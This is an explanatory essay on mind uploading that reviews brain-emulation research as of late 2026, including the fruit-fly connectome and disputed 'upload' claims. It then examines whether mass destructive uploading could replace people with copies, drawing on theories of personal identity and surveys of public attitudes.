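# Mind Uploading and Personal Identity: The Risk That People Are Replaced by Copies

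## What mind uploading is and what it would have to preserve

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind from a brain to a computer. The method most often proposed is whole-brain emulation, in which scientists would record the structure of a particular brain in fine detail, then build and run a computer model that works the way that brain did. The running model of a person's brain is called an *upload*, and the biological person whose brain was recorded is called the *original*. Nobody has yet uploaded a person, a mouse or a fly.

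An upload would have no body to age or fall ill, could restart from a saved copy after an accident, and might think faster than any biological brain. The original person would enjoy these benefits only if the procedure carried them over into the computer. It might instead end their life and create someone new who has their memories. Which happens depends partly on the engineering and partly on what a person is.

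### From a brain to a running model

According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory would first fix the brain with chemicals so that its fine structure cannot decay. It would then cut the brain into slices a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. With present methods, this happens after death and destroys the brain.

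Software then lines up the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, which is slow and expensive. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of which neurons connect to which others and where. For a whole human brain, the images alone would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, enough to fill more than two billion one-terabyte drives.

The third step is to work out how the mapped neurons behave. A connectome lacks most of the information needed for this, because electron microscopy shows little of the molecules that determine how strongly one neuron acts on another or how readily a neuron fires. If researchers recorded the animal's brain activity while it was alive, they can adjust the model until it reproduces the recordings. Otherwise, they have to infer behaviour from structure, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Recordings are also hard to get.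 The best ones cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and about half the neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, and they are mostly too slow to capture individual firings.

The last step is to run the model, connect it to a real or simulated body, and compare what it does with what the living brain did. If the two don't match, the researchers go back and collect whatever they missed.

Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word *emulation* for a model that gets the right outputs by the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. A *simulation* need only get the outputs right. Their illustration is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may catch the writer's style and opinions very well, but when a friend asks it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make up something plausible. A true emulation would find the memory,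 or find that there was none. (Whether anyone could rebuild the dead from diaries and similar records is a later question.)

### Three procedures

The steps above describe *destructive scan-and-copy*, in which the scan destroys the brain and the emulation starts afterwards. Chalmers (2014) reports in *Mind Uploading* that many people believe this will be the first form of uploading to become feasible, and current laboratory practice also suggests this.

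*Non-destructive scan-and-copy* would leave the original person unharmed, so that person and the upload would both exist. It would require imaging that can read single neurons and synapses through an intact skull. Chalmers did not foresee such technology in the near future, and today's hospital scanners still cannot pick out individual neurons.

*Gradual replacement* converts the brain piece by piece, without making a separate copy. In Chalmers's version, a microscopic device attaches itself to one neuron, learns to imitate it, and takes over its function. The device then moves to the next neuron, and so on until nothing biological is left. The person might be awake and talking throughout. No such device exists, but the procedure matters philosophically because it has no obvious moment at which one person stops existing and another starts.

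### Where the science stands at the end of 2026

The largest brain map so far, by number of neurons, is of a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced it in September in *A connectomics milestone*. It includes more than 166,000 neurons across the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many, and Januszewski and Jain say that modelling it is out of reach for now.

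The fly map is "complete" in that it includes essentially every traceable neuron, but it is still far from including every connection. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), the preprint behind the map, estimates that checking it took 44 person-years. Even so, only 40.1% of the synaptic connections that the software detected have both ends on a neuron that somebody had checked, which is as good as or better than earlier maps of the kind.

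Only samples of mammal brains have been mapped. Zanichelli and colleagues list a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons, and about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, which is less than a millionth of the brain. In the human sample, people had fully checked 104 neurons out of roughly 16,000 cells. These counts date from autumn 2025. The next whole brain to be mapped will probably be a young zebrafish's, and Januszewski and Jain's team has released a preliminary dataset that pairs wiring with recorded activity in the same fish. Such paired data are very rare, and the third step above depends on them.

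A model built from a full wiring diagram can do quite a lot, within limits. Researchers have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, yet the best models of the worm reproduce only its basic behaviours. A 2024 model of the whole adult fly brain represents, in very simplified form, all 139,255 neurons in an earlier map of a female's brain. It predicts which neurons respond when the fly tastes something and identifies the pathways for feeding and grooming.

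In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems joined that model to a virtual fly body, and its chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, an essay written in reply, describes how the system worked. Events in a virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model, which then runs for 15 milliseconds. The software reads a small, hand-picked set of output neurons and turns their activity into commands such as "walk forward" or "groom". Controllers already built into the virtual body then produce the movements. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this, and Eon's system had none of them. A short script that made the fly groom when it met dust and feed when it met sugar would have produced much the same video. Eon's own write-up, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was much more modest than the announcement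 and described the fly as "very much a work-in-progress".

Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington soon illustrated the objection with a control experiment, connecting a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly body and training the combination until it walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported the result and quoted Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceding that his company's fly is "not a full blown copy". If a worm's wiring can drive a fly's legs after enough training, then lifelike walking is poor evidence that anybody has copied a fly. A similar problem arose in September, when the new male map prompted hobbyists to make videos of "fly brains" playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could trace had no full loop from sensation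 to movement. Even Carboncopies, an organisation devoted to brain emulation, responded to the Eon claim by asking the field to agree on definitions and tests of success.

Much larger simulations exist, but they don't copy any individual's brain. *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*, from SciTechDaily, describes a mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which a team ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The team built it from general databases of mouse cell types and connections, so it represents a typical mouse rather than a particular one. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* reports that a network of simple firing units at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany has reached the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Thomas Nowotny, a physicist at the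 University of Sussex, commented that a network does not simulate the brain just by matching its size.

The main obstacle to uploading is probably measurement, not computing power. According to a review of "digital twin" brains, summarised in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, the main limit is that nobody can observe one living human brain closely enough to know what to put in the model. A Stanford project to build such a twin, described in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), still has five years of data collection ahead, and its feasibility is in doubt.

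Most of the models also omit neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond. Many ignore the shapes of neurons, the non-neuronal cells around them, and the slow changes in synapses that underlie learning. Some of these details may not matter, but which ones do is an open empirical question. It is a serious one for uploading because a brain model with fixed synapses could not form lasting memories.

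Forecasts are therefore loose. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives "likely a few decades" for a human emulation. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* is about as hopeful, largely because mapping has become much cheaper. A 2023 estimate for mapping a whole mouse brain was billions of dollars and up to 17 years, but the essay now suggests about $100 million and five years. The two forecasts are hardly independent, as both come from people connected to the *State of Brain Emulation Report*. They are also in tension with the view, which *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* attributes to much of the fly neuroscience community, that uploading even a fly was probably decades off.

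### Being the same and being exactly alike

Suppose the engineers succeed one day. The word "same" then starts to cause trouble, because it has two meanings.

Take two copies of a novel from one print run. They have the same words on the same pages and the same misprint in chapter four. They are exactly alike, and they are two books: burn one and the other is still on the shelf. Now take a single copy that somebody has owned for forty years. Its spine has cracked and its pages have yellowed, so it is no longer much like the book that left the shop, but it is that book. Philosophers say that the old copy is *numerically identical* to the book from the shop, meaning that they are one and the same thing. The two fresh copies are only *qualitatively identical*, or exactly alike. (People do also say "the same book" of a text, which survives as long as any copy does. Whether a person is more like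 a text or more like a copy is roughly what the theories of personal identity disagree about.)

When people ask whether they will survive until tomorrow, they are usually asking about numerical identity, which means whether anyone alive tomorrow will be *them*. Someone very similar to them is not obviously a substitute.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave this worry its best-known form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller on Earth steps into a booth and presses a button. A scanner destroys his body while recording the exact state of every cell. The record goes by radio to Mars, where another machine builds an identical body from new matter, including the cut from that morning's shave. The man who steps out on Mars remembers pressing the button and feels that he has simply arrived. Has the traveller gone to Mars, or did he die in the booth and get replaced by a replica?

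The machine in this story worked correctly, and the two answers are based on the same physical facts about what it did. Destructive scan-and-copy has the same structure, but Chalmers points out that the teletransporter rebuilds a person's physical organisation, whereas uploading keeps only the functional organisation and puts it in a different material. Somebody who thinks the traveller survives could therefore still doubt that a person would survive uploading.

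### Three ways an upload could fail

An invented case helps distinguish the ways uploading could fail. Oskar, a retired piano tuner of seventy-four, chooses destructive scan-and-copy, and a week later an upload greets his daughter from a screen.

The upload might be inaccurate. It might know his daughter's name but no longer hear that a string is slightly flat, or it might forget each new face within a minute because the engineers left out some process in the synapses. His daughter would notice such errors, and a decent set of tests would detect them. Subtler errors could slip through, such as a false memory of a summer that nobody else alive remembers. But whether the upload is accurate is an ordinary question of fact, and better scans and tests would catch more of these errors.

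Or the upload might be accurate but not conscious. It would find the flat string, tell Oskar's jokes with his timing and say how good it is to hear a piano again, all without experiencing anything. Philosophers call such a being a philosophical zombie. His daughter would not notice, because by assumption the upload behaves just as he would.

In the third case the upload is accurate and conscious, but he is not Oskar. Oskar died during the scan, and the upload is a new person who has existed for a week. He really hears the piano, remembers a childhood, and sincerely says he is relieved that the procedure worked, but he is mistaken about who he is. The daughter cannot tell this case from the zombie case or from success. Asking the upload does not help, because he would be just as sure of himself if he *were* Oskar.

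### Whether an accurate upload would be conscious

Philosophers disagree about the second failure because they disagree about what consciousness depends on. Biological theorists hold that consciousness is essentially biological, so no computer could have it, however faithfully it copied a brain's workings. Functionalists hold that what a system is made of doesn't matter, and that it is conscious if its parts affect one another in the right pattern. Biological theorists can compare consciousness to wetness, which a simulated rainstorm lacks, while functionalists can compare it to computation, which a simulated computer does perform.

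Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He observes that nobody can explain how silicon could give rise to experience, but nobody can explain how neurons do it either. His main argument imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do exactly the same job, so that the person's behaviour never changes. Their consciousness must then vanish at some point, fade gradually, or last to the end. If it vanishes, replacing a single neuron, or part of one, must at some point end all of the person's consciousness, which is very hard to believe. If it fades, there will be people partway through who, for example, see only in grey while believing and insisting that their colour vision is as good as ever. Chalmers finds that implausible too, and concludes that consciousness most likely lasts, and that a full upload would have it.

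The argument has force, but a biological theorist can accept the fading case. On Chalmers's own assumptions, what people say and believe about their experience depends on their functional organisation, which the replacement parts preserve. Their reports would stay the same even if their experience were fading, so the reports cannot show that it is not. The argument also assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does. Chalmers allows that a complete loss of consciousness is logically possible, and no instrument can settle the matter by detecting consciousness directly.

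Even if the functionalists are entirely right, the third failure is still possible. An upload could be accurate and fully conscious, and the original could still be dead. This is the risk at issue from here on. Chalmers imagines a twin who is identical to him molecule for molecule and has the same kinds of conscious states. If somebody kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead, so sharing an organisation and an inner life is not enough to make two beings the same person. An upload differs from the twin in one way that may matter. Its memories come from the original through the scan, and on some theories of identity that is enough for survival.

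## The argument that mass uploading could kill everyone who takes part

If Oskar's upload is a new person, Oskar has died and his daughter doesn't know it. Now suppose that over some decades nearly everyone in a society is uploaded as Oskar was, and that the uploads are accurate and conscious. If an upload is never the original person, then nearly everyone has died, but the uploads are sure that nobody has.

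The argument that this could really happen has five premises:

1. Many people will go through destructive scan-and-copy.
2. They, or whoever decides for them, will rely on a theory of personal identity that counts the upload as the same person.
3. That theory may be false.
4. If it is false, nothing that anyone observes afterwards will show it.
5. Nobody can undo the step.

The conclusion is only that a society *could* kill everyone who takes part and never find out. How likely that is depends mostly on how likely the theory is to be false, and therefore on the merits of its rivals, which need a separate discussion. The other four premises can be tested without deciding which theory is right.

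### Why people would upload

In an influential 1994 article for the magazine *Extropy*, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued that uploads would spread. He supposed that engineers would learn to copy brains before they learned to write software as capable as a person. Uploads would then be the only machines able to do most skilled jobs, and investors would pay to create them. Even early uploads with crude artificial eyes and fingers could write novels or do mathematics. Hanson expected some people to volunteer even if the scan destroyed their brains.

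Uploads could be much faster than other workers. Hanson imagined one with a body seven millimetres tall and a brain running about 260 times faster than a human one. Uploads would also be cheap to copy, with their training included. Hanson gives the example of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. An investor offers to lend her the money for a second brain and body, and she agrees because the copy could repay the loan and still have a life worth living. She keeps agreeing to such offers until the pay for contract lawyers has fallen to the lowest she will accept. By then many of the other contract lawyers have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of the profession consists of copies of her.

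This would create a great many uploads, but it wouldn't require many people to be scanned. Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all the jobs. Everyone else would have reason to fear the uploads but no obvious reason to become one. Hanson advised them to own shares, because with enough of their wealth in companies that lend to uploads, they could stop working and still get richer.

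Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World*, a guest post about Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*, calls this too optimistic. It argues that uploads cleverer than biological humans would find a way to take that income too, and that without some sort of welfare the humans would die out. That would be a catastrophe, but the humans would die because they had lost their livelihoods, not because of a mistake about personal identity.

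Something else would have to lead most of humanity to upload, possibly the wish to keep up with faster minds. Chalmers thinks that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core entirely. They would face this pressure whether the faster minds were uploads or artificial intelligences. Hanson's labour market, by contrast, depends on human-level AI not arriving before uploading, which was a much safer assumption in 1994 than it is now.

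The prospect of death is another possible reason to upload. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci holds that Captain Kirk of *Star Trek* dies each time he uses the transporter. SelfAwarePatterns' *Massimo Pigliucci’s pessimistic view of mind uploading* (2014), a blog post written in reply, points out that someone with two weeks to live would risk only those two weeks by uploading. Hanson guessed that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, who had arranged to be frozen after death. Some healthy people are planning ahead too. According to Émile Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has signed up with the start-up Nectome to have his brain preserved for uploading.

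If uploading became cheap and ordinary, most of the population could eventually be uploaded, one generation at a time, even if people did it only when they were dying. If they were wrong to believe they would survive the process, each would lose very little, since they were about to die anyway. The loss would be large only if people uploaded with decades left to live. Competition could push them to do that, because anyone who waited until eighty would spend most of a career working against faster minds.

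Governments might ban uploading. Hanson argued that, without strong international agreement, a ban would only delay uploading until another country developed it, and that even a world government might miss covert projects. He added that computers would keep improving during the delay, so the change would be more sudden when it came. These are reasonable predictions about a profitable technology, and it is plausible, though not certain, that many people will use destructive uploading once it exists and works.

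### Why the believers would multiply

In his article, Hanson also explains why confidence in uploading might spread whether or not it was justified. An upload could make a copy of herself for a risky venture, knowing that the copy would most likely fail, run out of money and lose its brain and body. Many people would refuse because they would regard this as somebody's death. Others would think it hardly worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since "they" would lose only what had happened since the copying. Hanson expected evolution to favour the relaxed attitude, because people who have it would take more of the profitable risks, earn more and be able to pay for more copies, which would share the attitude.

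Something similar would happen when people decide whether to be scanned. Those who already believe that a copy would be themselves have the least reason to hesitate, so they would tend to go first. A later poll might find that nearly all uploads agree that uploading preserves the person, but this would mostly reflect who had agreed to be scanned and who had then made the most copies.

People can rely on a theory of personal identity without having worked it out. The Scientific American post is cautious about uploading, suggests there is a case for delaying some of the research behind it, and discusses at length the concern that uploads might not be conscious. But it says near the beginning that an upload would "in a sense" be you, and does not return to the point. A hospital could make the same assumption on a consent form, and so could a pension office that kept paying an upload as the same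 citizen. A government, or an AI carrying out the transition, could make it for everyone.

Some people would upload without believing that they would survive. A dying woman might upload because she thinks it gives her a one in ten chance of survival. A composer might only want somebody to finish the symphony. If uploads are new people, these two die as well, but nobody has deceived them. The premise about reliance is needed to explain why many healthy people, who are not gambling, would upload.

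People who are enthusiastic about technology don't always hold the belief either. Torres quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who wants people to become immortal and change radically. Thiel said of uploading, "I'd rather have my body."

### What people think of uploading now

Psychologists have started to study attitudes to uploading. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*, reported four studies with 952 participants. The participants read a short story, based on an idea of the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which a scientist puts microscopic machines into his body. The machines replace his neurons one by one and copy the function of each to a computer. They then shut down, his body goes limp, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants answered questions such as whether he had acted irresponsibly and whether the law should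 forbid what he did, mostly on seven-point scales.

The first study had 268 American participants, recruited online. The second had 160 visitors to a public library in Espoo, Finland, who each read one of four versions in which the scientist moved into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. The destination made no significant difference. In the third study, 221 people at the same library read either that the scientist's brain had stopped while his heart kept beating, or that both had stopped. Some also read how he felt afterwards. None of this changed their judgements. The last study had 303 Finnish students, who answered online.

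Science fiction fans approved more in all four studies, and people who cared strongly about moral purity approved less. People more easily disgusted by sexual matters also approved less in the two studies where the researchers analysed this trait. These influences were modest, and among the students all three together explained about 9% of the variation in approval.

In their third study, Laakasuo and colleagues found that people who were more anxious about death approved somewhat more of the scientist. They also report that people who condemned suicide approved more, and they conclude that the public sees uploading as a way of extending life, not of dying.

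The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The effect of death anxiety was small, and it was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included disgust. The suicide result may even contradict the conclusion. The questionnaire's four statements were all sympathetic to suicide (one was "People should have the right to take their own lives"), and according to the methods section, a higher score meant more approval. If so, people who approved of uploading tended to be more tolerant of suicide. Either way, the association disappeared when the researchers accounted for participants' moral values.

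Another problem is that the story ends with the scientist waking up in the computer, so the participants were in effect told that he survived. The brain stopped in both versions of the third study, and nobody read a version in which the original woke up next to the upload. Participants could also approve of a fictional scientist's experiment on himself without being willing to volunteer. The studies show that ordinary readers can follow a story in which a mind moves into a machine, but not how many would risk their lives on it. A press summary, *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), even says that the participants in one Finnish study disapproved of uploading in general, whatever the destination.

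A later survey by Laakasuo's group, *The dark path to eternal life* (2021), asked who might be keenest on uploading. According to PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (2021), 1,007 people recruited online gave their views on uploading, answered twelve moral dilemmas and filled in personality and disgust questionnaires. Those who would sacrifice one person for the greater good approved of uploading more. So did those who scored high on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends, even after the researchers controlled for their moral views. The abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Machiavellianism Predicts Approval of Mind Upload Technology*, presents this as support for AI safety researchers' worry about who would adopt the technology first.

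*Would you exchange your soul for immortality* (2023) found lower approval among people who believed in an afterlife or felt that their existence mattered. It had the same number of participants as the other paper, 1,007, so the two may describe the same people and shouldn't count as independent evidence. If these patterns carried over to real decisions, early uploads would differ from the rest of the population in their values and religious beliefs. But none of these results measures how many people think an upload would be the same person or how sure they are, which is the information that matters most to the argument.

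### Why a million happy uploads would prove nothing

The example of Oskar's daughter shows why the mistake would be so hard to detect. Suppose uploading has become routine, thorough tests have shown the uploads to be accurate, and she grants that they are conscious. She gives a probability of 0.4 to the hypothesis that an upload is the original person (*Same*) and 0.6 to the hypothesis that it is somebody new (*New*). Then an upload sincerely tells her, "I survived."

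Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her new probability for *Same*:

P(Same | report) = P(report | Same) × 0.4 ÷ [P(report | Same) × 0.4 + P(report | New) × 0.6]

How much the report should change her view depends on how probable it is under each hypothesis. Oskar would almost certainly make it, and so would a new person with all his memories. Suppose the probability is 0.99 in both cases, to allow for a few uploads who wake up confused. Her updated probability is then 0.396 ÷ (0.396 + 0.594) = 0.4, which is where she started. A million reports would also leave her at 0.4, because each one multiplies the probabilities of both hypotheses by 0.99, and the factors cancel.

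It matters that the two predictions are exactly equal. If *Same* made each report even 0.001 per cent more likely than *New* did, a million reports would multiply the odds in favour of *Same* by about 22,000, and she could be practically certain that her father had survived. But there is good reason to think the predictions are equal. The hypotheses differ only in who is speaking. The scan, the computer and every step of the program are identical under both, and those things determine what the upload says.

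A believer in souls might not accept that the mistake would be undetectable. If a soul makes Oskar who he is and also does some of his thinking, then an upload without his soul should behave oddly. If the upload chatted and tuned pianos just as he did, that would be evidence that this theory is wrong or that the soul had moved. The mistake is undetectable only on theories in which identity has no effect of its own on behaviour, which include the main theories philosophers now defend.

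Observation can still help with other doubts. Oskar's son, who hasn't seen any test results, gives a probability of 0.5 to the theory that an accurate copy would be his father, and a probability of 0.8 that the scan was accurate. If survival requires both, his probability that his father survived is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, the same as his sister's. Unlike hers, his rises to 0.5 when he learns that the scan was accurate. Further observation can't change it after that, because all the remaining doubt is about the theory.

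Real people would probably not be so disciplined. When an ordinary medical treatment kills people, doctors notice the deaths and stop using it. If uploading killed people, every dead patient's copy would recommend the procedure. Hanson expected many people to believe that uploads have feelings simply because they act as if they do, and people might well come to believe, for a similar reason, that patients survive uploading. Public confidence could keep rising for decades without any new evidence.

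### Whether any other evidence could count

If Oskar doesn't survive, he won't be there to find out, and if he does, he can't confirm it by waking up in the computer. *Same* and *New* both predict that the upload will be awake and remember Oskar's life, so observing this doesn't settle the matter. The observation "I, Oskar, am awake" would settle it, but the upload can't make that observation without already knowing that it is Oskar.

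Another idea is to connect the original to the copy. SelfAwarePatterns' *Mind uploading and continuity* (2025) suggests that a biological mind linked to its upload might be able to experience being both. If copies could also share memories, they would more easily think of one another as themselves, because each would remember having been the others. A practical obstacle, the post notes, is that a brain has no data port and no addressable memory.

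Even a perfect link would not resolve the main difficulty. Someone who had used it might report, "I was in both places at once," but the link would physically cause that memory whether one person had spanned two brains or two people had shared their experiences. On some theories, joining the two systems could turn what would have been two people into one. The link would then change the outcome of the procedure, which is more useful than evidence, but no test would confirm that it had done so. A link also needs a living original, so it would have to come before any destructive scan.

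Some people think surgeons have already done the relevant experiment. In the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth describes an operation for hard-to-reach brain aneurysms in which surgeons cool the patient until patterned activity between neurons stops, for up to an hour. Hayworth imagines a patient who refuses the operation because of a philosophical argument and dies as a result. A real doctor, he says, would point to the hundreds of reports of patients who went on to lead high-functioning lives.

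Those reports have the same weakness as the uploads' reports. A new person who woke up in the patient's body with the patient's memories would also go home and lead a high-functioning life. Nobody seriously doubts that the patients survive, but that is because they keep the same living body and the same brain. Most theories of identity require no more than that, and uploading preserves neither.

However, Hayworth's example exposes a weakness in the argument, because undetectable error is not unique to uploading. A sceptic could say that people die every night when they fall asleep and that someone new wakes up each morning, and nothing people said on waking could refute this. It would still be silly to stay awake for that reason. The fact that a mistake would be undetectable is a reason to avoid something only when there is also a serious chance of a mistake, and for uploading that depends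 on the theories of personal identity. Refusing a procedure merely because nobody can prove that people survive it could also lead to deaths, as it does for Hayworth's patient.

A better argument could move Oskar's daughter from 0.4. Philosophers might find that a theory contradicts itself, or that it has absurd consequences in cases where everyone agrees about who is who. They can do this work before anybody is scanned. An upload would give them no new evidence about personal identity, so the usual reason for waiting doesn't apply, and the Scientific American post warns that waiting until the technology is available could be too late.

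### Whether anyone could go back

A destructive scan leaves no brain to return to. The scan data might still be in storage, and an advanced enough laboratory might use it to grow or print a new biological Oskar. Whether that would bring him back depends on why the upload was not him.

If the upload was not Oskar because no copy is ever the original person, then the rebuilt man is just another copy and Oskar is still dead. But some people might accept that Parfit's traveller survives the trip to Mars and deny that anybody survives as software, because they think a person has to be made of flesh. On that view, the rebuilt man would be Oskar, back after a gap. So the claim that nobody can undo the step is true on many theories, but on this one it is true only if nobody keeps the scans. Even if the scans were kept, the laboratory might see no reason to rebuild Oskar, because his upload would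 be telling everyone that he was fine.

People who had stayed biological could in principle stop a mass uploading programme. If everyone had uploaded, the uploads might one day bring back the species by raising human children from stored embryos, but this would not bring back anyone who had gone through the scanner.

### The charge of suicide

Some philosophers think uploading would very likely kill the person uploaded. In a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher reports that Pigliucci thinks an upload probably would not be conscious and that, even if it were, the original person probably would not have survived. Pigliucci was replying to Chalmers in *Mind uploading: a philosophical counter-analysis* (2014). Torres quotes him as saying that anyone who pressed the upload button would be committing "a very technologically sophisticated (and likely very,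 very expensive) form of suicide." The philosopher Susan Schneider, in an interview with Nautilus, also called uploading suicide rather than digital immortality.

Torres distinguishes uploading a mind from uploading a self. A program can be copied and pasted, so there could be two uploads of one mind. But if both were *you* and one of them died, you would be alive and dead at the same time. If one were in France and the other in China, you would be in two places at once. Torres concludes that selves can't be duplicated and therefore can't be uploaded.

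The contradiction is real, but it arises only if both copies are you, so it doesn't show that a single upload would be somebody else. To show that, Torres also needs the principle that whether an upload is you can't depend on whether another copy exists. Many philosophers accept something like this principle and others reject it, so the argument turns the dispute about uploading into a dispute about the principle.

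"Suicide" is also not quite the right word, because nearly everyone in a mass uploading would mean to live. If uploading does kill people, those who upload in good faith are more like patients who take a poison that their doctor sincerely prescribed as medicine. More of the responsibility then falls on whoever offered the uploading. If a government or a machine decided for other people, "killing" would be more accurate.

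### Who counts as "us"

Existential risk is the usual term for threats to the survival or the long-term future of humanity. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Andrea Sauchelli shows that whether a procedure that killed nearly everyone would count as such a risk depends on what human beings are. Nick Bostrom's influential definition covers anything that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. Other definitions refer to the survival or the value of "humanity". Sauchelli observes that writers who use these definitions rarely say exactly who is included.

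Most of them seem willing to include more than *Homo sapiens*. If our distant descendants evolved into a new species but still had minds like ours and could appreciate our culture, few would say that we had gone extinct. So we could define "us" as *Homo sapiens* plus any later organisms related to it in the right way. But this definition would exclude uploads, which are not organisms. Sauchelli points out that people who expect to survive as uploads can't consistently accept it, since they think we could still exist after all such organisms were gone.

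Sauchelli then compares animalism, the view that each of us is a human organism, with the psychological approach, the view that each of us is a mind or self that normally depends on an organism but is not the same thing. Suppose the environment deteriorates and people can survive only by gradually replacing their bodies with artificial parts until just the upper brain is left, perhaps returning to biological bodies later. An animalist has to say that humanity went extinct, because the organisms didn't last through such a large change. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree, and that they would do better to adopt some version of the psychological approach.

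That approach also leaves open whether we would survive uploading. If the mental states that make us who we are can occur only in living tissue, uploading everyone would be the end of us, but if they can occur in any suitably organised system, we might continue. If memory is essential to our survival, as it may be on the psychological approach, an event that cut the causal chains behind everyone's memories could also destroy us, even if it left every body unharmed. Animalists would not count this as a danger to our survival. Sauchelli does not choose between the theories but doubts that digital systems can have our kind of consciousness.

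People who assess large-scale risks can't decide whether mass uploading is an existential risk without assuming some view of what we are. Torres offers terms that avoid part of this difficulty. *Terminal extinction* happens when our species dies out, and *final extinction* when it dies out and leaves no successors. If everybody uploaded, extinction would be terminal but not final. Torres accuses many technologists of calling themselves opponents of human extinction when they oppose only the final kind.

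However, these terms describe what happens to a species, while the argument about uploading concerns individual people. If uploads are the same people as the originals, our species could disappear without anyone dying. If they are different people, billions could die and there might still be no existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because intelligent life from Earth would be flourishing on computers.

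### A different way for the future to go wrong

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom described a somewhat similar bad future, in which uploads and other artificial minds compete in an economy that rewards only efficiency. Minds that spend time on play, friendship or art lose to minds that don't. Others hand over more and more of their mental work to specialised modules, until what is left may not be conscious. The result could be an enormously productive civilisation with nobody in it to enjoy anything. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's notes on his later book *Superintelligence*, lists some steps towards such a future. Emulations would be so cheap to copy that it would often be convenient to make one for a task and then switch it off. Employers would probably select people who liked working, and it is not obvious whether those workers would be happy.

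Bostrom's scenario is bad because of what the successful minds are like. In a mistaken mass transition, by contrast, the uploads could be as conscious, playful and affectionate as the people they replaced, and the total happiness in the world might even increase. The loss would be the deaths of the people who were scanned, which that total would not reflect.

Preventing one disaster would not prevent the other. A reliable test for consciousness and strong labour laws for uploads would do a lot to avert Bostrom's future, but Oskar's daughter still wouldn't know whether her father was alive. She would need a correct theory of identity for that, and it would not stop competition from wearing away everything he enjoyed. The two problems could also make each other worse. Hanson's economy favours uploads who see the end of a copy as being like forgetting a party. As their share of the population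 grew, fewer people would think there was any question about whether a person survives uploading.

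## What the main theories of personal identity say about an upload

Oskar's daughter thinks there is a 40% chance that her father survived, and only a better argument can change her estimate. Such arguments come from rival theories about what it takes for a person to go on existing. Suppose, as the simplest case, that the scan destroyed Oskar's brain and that there is exactly one upload, which is accurate and conscious. Is that upload Oskar?

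### Psychological continuity

Most philosophers who have written about personal identity in the past century have tied a person's survival to the mind, an idea that goes back to John Locke. In the 1690s, Locke imagined a prince's soul entering a cobbler's body and bringing the prince's memories with it. He thought the person in the cobbler's body would then be the prince.

On a simple reading of Locke, you are whichever past person's experiences you can remember. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* explains why this can't be right. A student pays a fine for overdue library books. In middle age, as a lawyer, she remembers paying it. In old age, she remembers her legal career but nothing of her youth. By the memory test, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the student is not the old woman, which is impossible. The test also implies that you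 are not the person who slept dreamlessly in your bed last night, because you remember nothing of those hours.

Sydney Shoemaker and Derek Parfit repaired the theory by replacing memory with a broader causal link. A person today has a *psychological connection* to someone in the past if she is in her present mental states largely because of the states the earlier person was in. Memories count, but so do beliefs, intentions and traits of character that have simply lasted. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of these connections. The theory is then that an earlier and a later person are the same if and only if the later one is psychologically continuous with the earlier one, through the right kind of cause. The old woman is now the student, by way of the lawyer, and the sleeper shares most of her beliefs with the person who wakes. (Most versions add that nobody else may be continuous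 with the original at the same time, which becomes important once there are two uploads.)

The best argument for the psychological theory of personal identity is a thought experiment about a brain transplant. Suppose surgeons put Oskar's brain into another man's empty skull, and the patient wakes up and asks for Oskar's daughter. Most people feel that the patient is Oskar, and the obvious explanation is that Oskar's mind moved with his brain.

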